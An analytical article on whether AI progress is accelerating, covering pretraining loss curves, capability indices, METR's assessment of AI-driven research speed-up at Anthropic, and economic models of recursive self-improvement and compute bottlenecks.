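On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses in response. According to Techkoll, METR thinks these also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the years before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

That pattern favours the backlog explanation for much of OpenAI's speed-up, because a company that never paused would have less to catch up on. The faster fall at Anthropic, if it is real, suggests that something else also helped both companies, perhaps AI, better chips or methods that their researchers discovered independently.

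The companies measured loss on different text, so we can compare the shapes of the two curves only loosely and their values not at all. Code full of standard phrases is easier to predict than a novel, so a model can have a lower loss because its test is easier. Even on identical text, the tokenizers would have to match for loss per token to be comparable. Suppose company A's model has a loss of 0.80 per token and averages four characters per token, while company B's has a loss of 0.70 and averages three. Per character, A's loss is 0.20 and B's is 0.23, so A's model is better even though its published loss is higher.

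Falls of the same size can also require different amounts of growth in effective compute. If one test has a floor of 0.3 and the other has a floor of 0.6, going from 0.9 to 0.8 closes a sixth of the gap to the floor on the first test and a third on the second. If α were the same for both, the second improvement would need more than twice as much growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

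### Why capability scores show no break

The ECI and METR's capability index show no speed-up when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. This is surprising, because a model that predicts text better should usually be more capable. GPT-4.5 had a loss about 0.027 lower than GPT-4o's and scored ten points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. At that rate, nine months of the 2026 decline would lower loss by about 0.117 and add 43 points. Epoch AI's trend for leading models, which Ivanov puts at 16.6 points a year, would add only 12 in that time.

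A conversion rate based on one pair of models is unreliable, and OpenAI may have improved GPT-4.5 in other ways, but the difference is still large enough to matter.

On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note. Techkoll reports that they think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Both affect benchmark scores, because the indices let models write answers of varying length. In OpenAI's models, the balance between the two has changed over time. The following invented figures show how a break in the trend of one might not be visible in the total.

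| Year | Points from lower loss | Points from better use of tokens | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 2026 | 11 | 5 | 16 |

The first row resembles what happened when reasoning models arrived in 2024. The capability scores that Epoch AI analysed began rising faster while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Kaplan writes that large-scale RL greatly increased capabilities but hardly changed loss. Among Ivanov's open models with equal losses, ECI scores also rose, by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise among the leading open models.

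The second row has less support. For the total to stay on trend, gains from using more tokens must have slowed just as pretraining sped up. That might happen if OpenAI moved staff and chips to pretraining, but METR's explanation is still a hypothesis, and it comes from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. The capability scores would also be easier to explain if measurement problems had exaggerated the break in loss.

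### What data would settle it?

The most helpful evidence would be the version of OpenAI's graph that Raschka asks for, with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the recent models lie on the same curve as the older ones, larger training runs explain the faster improvement. If they lie well below it, better methods or data must have contributed. OpenAI would also need to say when it finished pretraining each model, because release dates can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

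Other data would separate the remaining explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Accumulated research | Methods from 2024 and 2025 supply most of the gain when OpenAI adds them to an older model |
| Better data | Old training methods reach much lower losses on the new data |
| Help from AI | The methods responsible are recent, and records show that AI agents found or tested many of them |
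| Measurement problems | The break shrinks on new web text and code from elsewhere, with loss measured per character |
| METR's explanation of the capability scores | Scores show a break when every model has the same limit on output tokens |

The next few models will help test the backlog explanation even if OpenAI publishes none of this. A backlog can be used up only once, so if it caused most of the break, the loss should soon begin to fall more slowly. Another year at 0.156 would be hard to explain with a backlog. A slowdown alone wouldn't prove the explanation, though, because ordinary scaling also leads to one.

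## Can AI that does AI research sustain the trend?

AI already speeds up AI research, but by current estimates it could not keep progress exponential without more researchers and chips each year. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR thinks AI caused most of the speedup, but Anthropic has kept much of the evidence secret, and a change in training methods could explain part of the speedup.

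### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Better models help researchers find better methods, which in turn produce better models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines "recursive self-improvement" as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The company says it has not yet reached this point.

Feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration, because new methods may get harder to find as the old ones improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out which effect is stronger. In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so doubling the efficiency of its methods doubles its research effort. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

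If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency enables exactly one more, and growth is exponential. The growth rate rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. In the equation that Bloom and colleagues applied to chips, r is 1/β, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
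|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| All four | 2.6 years | 4 years | 15 years |

If r is 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration. If r is 0.5, progress slows even though AI does all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but it would do so only if r is high enough.

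A high r isn't enough to produce acceleration either. For chips, a β of 0.2 gives an r of 5, yet Moore's law did not accelerate. Denser chips didn't do the research themselves, so research effort rose far more slowly than density.

### How strong the loop is now

People still do much of the research, so we also need to know how much a better model adds to it. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

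loop strength = r × u × p

u is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the ECI, and p is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Progress accelerates without more people or chips if u × p is above 1.

They estimate p at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives r = 1. A one-point gain must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

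The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. In an Anthropic survey from April 2026, staff said AI made them about four times as productive. If they were right, and AI gave no speedup in February 2025, productivity rose by 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which gives a loop strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain.

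A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. Each improvement leads to a further 0.56 of an improvement, which leads to 0.56² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. If staff and chips kept growing steadily, methods would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help. If they stopped growing, progress would slow, though less sharply than without AI.

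The 15% threshold is sensitive to how fast methods have been improving. The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of that rate, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the sixfold rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the loop would already be close to the threshold. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

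The 9% is also an average over about a year, and each extra point probably adds more now than it did at the start. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Experiments need chips

The main obstacle is the computing power needed to test ideas. AI can write the code for ten experiments in an afternoon, but a company still has to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs used 10%.

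How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. In Tadepalli's formula for research labour and compute, it partly can. If researchers become four times as productive on the same chips, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). In the fully automated example, progress would then accelerate only if r exceeded about 1.8 (1/0.55), unless the new methods also meant that experiments needed less compute.

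If thinking can't replace experiments at all, the limit is stricter. Suppose a test takes two days to program and three days to run. Even if AI did the programming instantly, researchers who ran one test after another would work only 1.7 times as fast. Economists have used companies' spending to try to estimate which case is closer to the truth, but the results were inconclusive.

AI may also help with only some parts of training. The parts that don't get cheaper then limit the total gain, as in the earlier example of computing and nursing care. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the other parts too. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making finished models run faster, and least with new model designs, which may be expensive to test.

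Better models bring in revenue that can help pay for more chips, which allow larger training runs and more experiments. This second loop strengthens the first, but it is slower because factories and power stations take time to build and local opposition can block projects. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after such opposition.

### Methods that pay off only at larger scale

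Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain from better methods came from inventions that work better with more compute. If that is a general rule, AI could discover excellent methods and still be unable to use them. Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for capability, C, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute:

Ordinary methods: C = A × T

Scale-limited methods: C = min(A, T) × T

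In the second formula, better methods help only until A reaches T.

| A | T | Capability, ordinary methods | Capability, scale-limited methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

In the third row, AI has made the methods four times as good, but under the second formula capability hasn't changed. When training compute then doubles, capability quadruples, because the larger run can use existing methods that the smaller one couldn't. The feedback loop would therefore need a growing supply of chips for training as well as for experiments. The second formula is deliberately extreme, and real methods probably fall between the two formulas.

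Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another reading of the evidence, that researchers may have developed methods for large scale because compute was growing. Without that growth, they would have had no reason to look for methods that help only at a scale they would never reach, and no way to test them. By the same logic, researchers or AI systems with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

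Progress on small models gives this reading some support. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 about 700-fold, or 2.5-fold a year, even though the target never changed. That rate is close to the usual estimates for large models. The evidence is limited because the people training small models could borrow ideas from companies with far more compute.

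### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the loop comes from METR's study of one company, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with staff. Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for unreleased models.

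Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

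In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged from all the evidence that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Readers can't fully check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

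Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change of pace, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out. Including the internal models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. There may still have been both a jump and a faster pace. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well.

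### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so progress in methods must have sped up by more than the headline figure. If methods and training compute each supplied half of the progress before October 2025, and compute still contributes as much per year, methods must now supply 1.4 units of progress for every 0.5 they supplied before, or almost three times as much.

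The better methods could have come from AI, new staff or an unrelated discovery. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace with AI and would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace without it.

The interviews suggest how AI might have helped. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay notes that the published report redacts one researcher's favourite explanation, labelling it only a "non-AI factor". EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that staff disagreed about how much AI contributed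 and that METR had no decisive evidence.

In informal polls, staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave little weight to this estimate because people had voted quickly and a faster programmer may still have to wait for a training run. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own. METR mainly argues that AI helps people do research.

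Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In the public version of its August Risk Report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible. METR read the private version and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

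Tadepalli objects that METR, in attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, credits it for extra experiments that also needed extra chips. Once AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company buys more computing power to test their additional ideas. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour gets 55% of the credit under his formula. Applying that share to METR's 80% reduces AI's contribution to 44% of the acceleration.

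METR's statement about training compute doesn't answer this, because experiments use separate compute. But the 44% is based on the assumption that Anthropic could expand its experiments as fast as its researchers' productivity grew, which a shortage of chips would prevent. The calculation also counts the extra chips as a separate cause, although by Tadepalli's own argument, Anthropic bought them because AI had made chips more useful.

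### Was it a late boost from reasoning models?

The writer nostalgebraist thinks the speed-up may have little to do with AI doing research. If RL made OpenAI's ECI scores rise about twice as fast in 2024, it could have done the same for Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited the 2024 speed-up to AI agents, which were too weak at the time.

If AI that does AI research had caused a second doubling after the one in 2024, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before reasoning models. But each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. For example, if OpenAI went from 8 to 16 points a year in 2024, and Anthropic went from 10 to 20 in late 2025, Anthropic would have doubled its own pace, but the leading company's pace would have risen only from 16 to 20, or 25%.

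METR likewise found that the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also warned, according to EconoTimes, that Anthropic's comparatively slow growth before the break could have inflated the ratio. nostalgebraist's account would explain that slow growth.

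The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. For the explanation to be right, Anthropic must have waited until later that year to use RL on a large scale, or the benefits must have taken that long to appear. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on RL and training compute, which could settle the question, but they aren't public.

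The accounts conflict less than they seem to. METR accepts that something other than AI mattered in late 2025, when nostalgebraist places the break, and its 80% figure is for October 2026. A change in training could have started the acceleration, and AI help could have become the main cause as models improved. METR's view deserves more weight because it had access to the data and nostalgebraist didn't, but its 80% figure is a guess.

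New models should make the causes easier to tell apart. If the main cause is that Anthropic adopted RL late, its scores should keep rising at the new pace. If the main cause is AI doing AI research, the pace should keep increasing as the models get better. dprkay suspects that this has begun, with a speed-up that was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently, but the scores are too noisy to confirm it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted much of that analysis too.

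### What agents can achieve alone

In July 2026, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, the public training contest, to test how much AI agents could improve a training program without human help. It measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people with a smaller budget and less with a larger one.

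METR first estimated the cost of having people improve the program. Two experienced contestants said that speeding it up by a further 1% took about 16 hours of work, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500. It then gave agents the record-holding program from March 2026, which took about 86 seconds to run, and let them spend more than $10,000 on computing and experiments.

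The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in running times and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, with expenditure horizons of up to about $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, a horizon of $3,000 means a gain of about 1.2%, or one second. Cunningham also led this test. He and his colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars.

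They compare this to picking apples. An agent quickly takes the fruit it can reach, and searching longer doesn't help it reach higher. If so, running more copies of the same model would add little to research, and progress would depend on better models or on people finding what the agents can't.

The human cost is a rough estimate from two interviews, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If people cost twice as much, the horizon would roughly double, but the agents would still stop improving the program at about the same point. METR tested agents working alone, which is a more serious limitation. People using agents could do much better than either people or agents alone. Anthropic's researchers mostly work this way, so the result is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic.

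The result is also several months old. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra. There was no improvement with GPT-5 and a small one with GPT-5.5, which suggests that newer models would do better, but it's unclear by how much.

### How much of the research does Claude lead?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and those ratings may be wrong about who led a piece of work.

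Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the February share was 1%, a straight line through the two figures reaches 50% in early 2027, while an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches it in October 2026.

Even a correct forecast of the share wouldn't be enough to predict how fast research will go. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. At 90%, the speed-up would be tenfold, provided the remaining tenth didn't include the longest waits for experiments.
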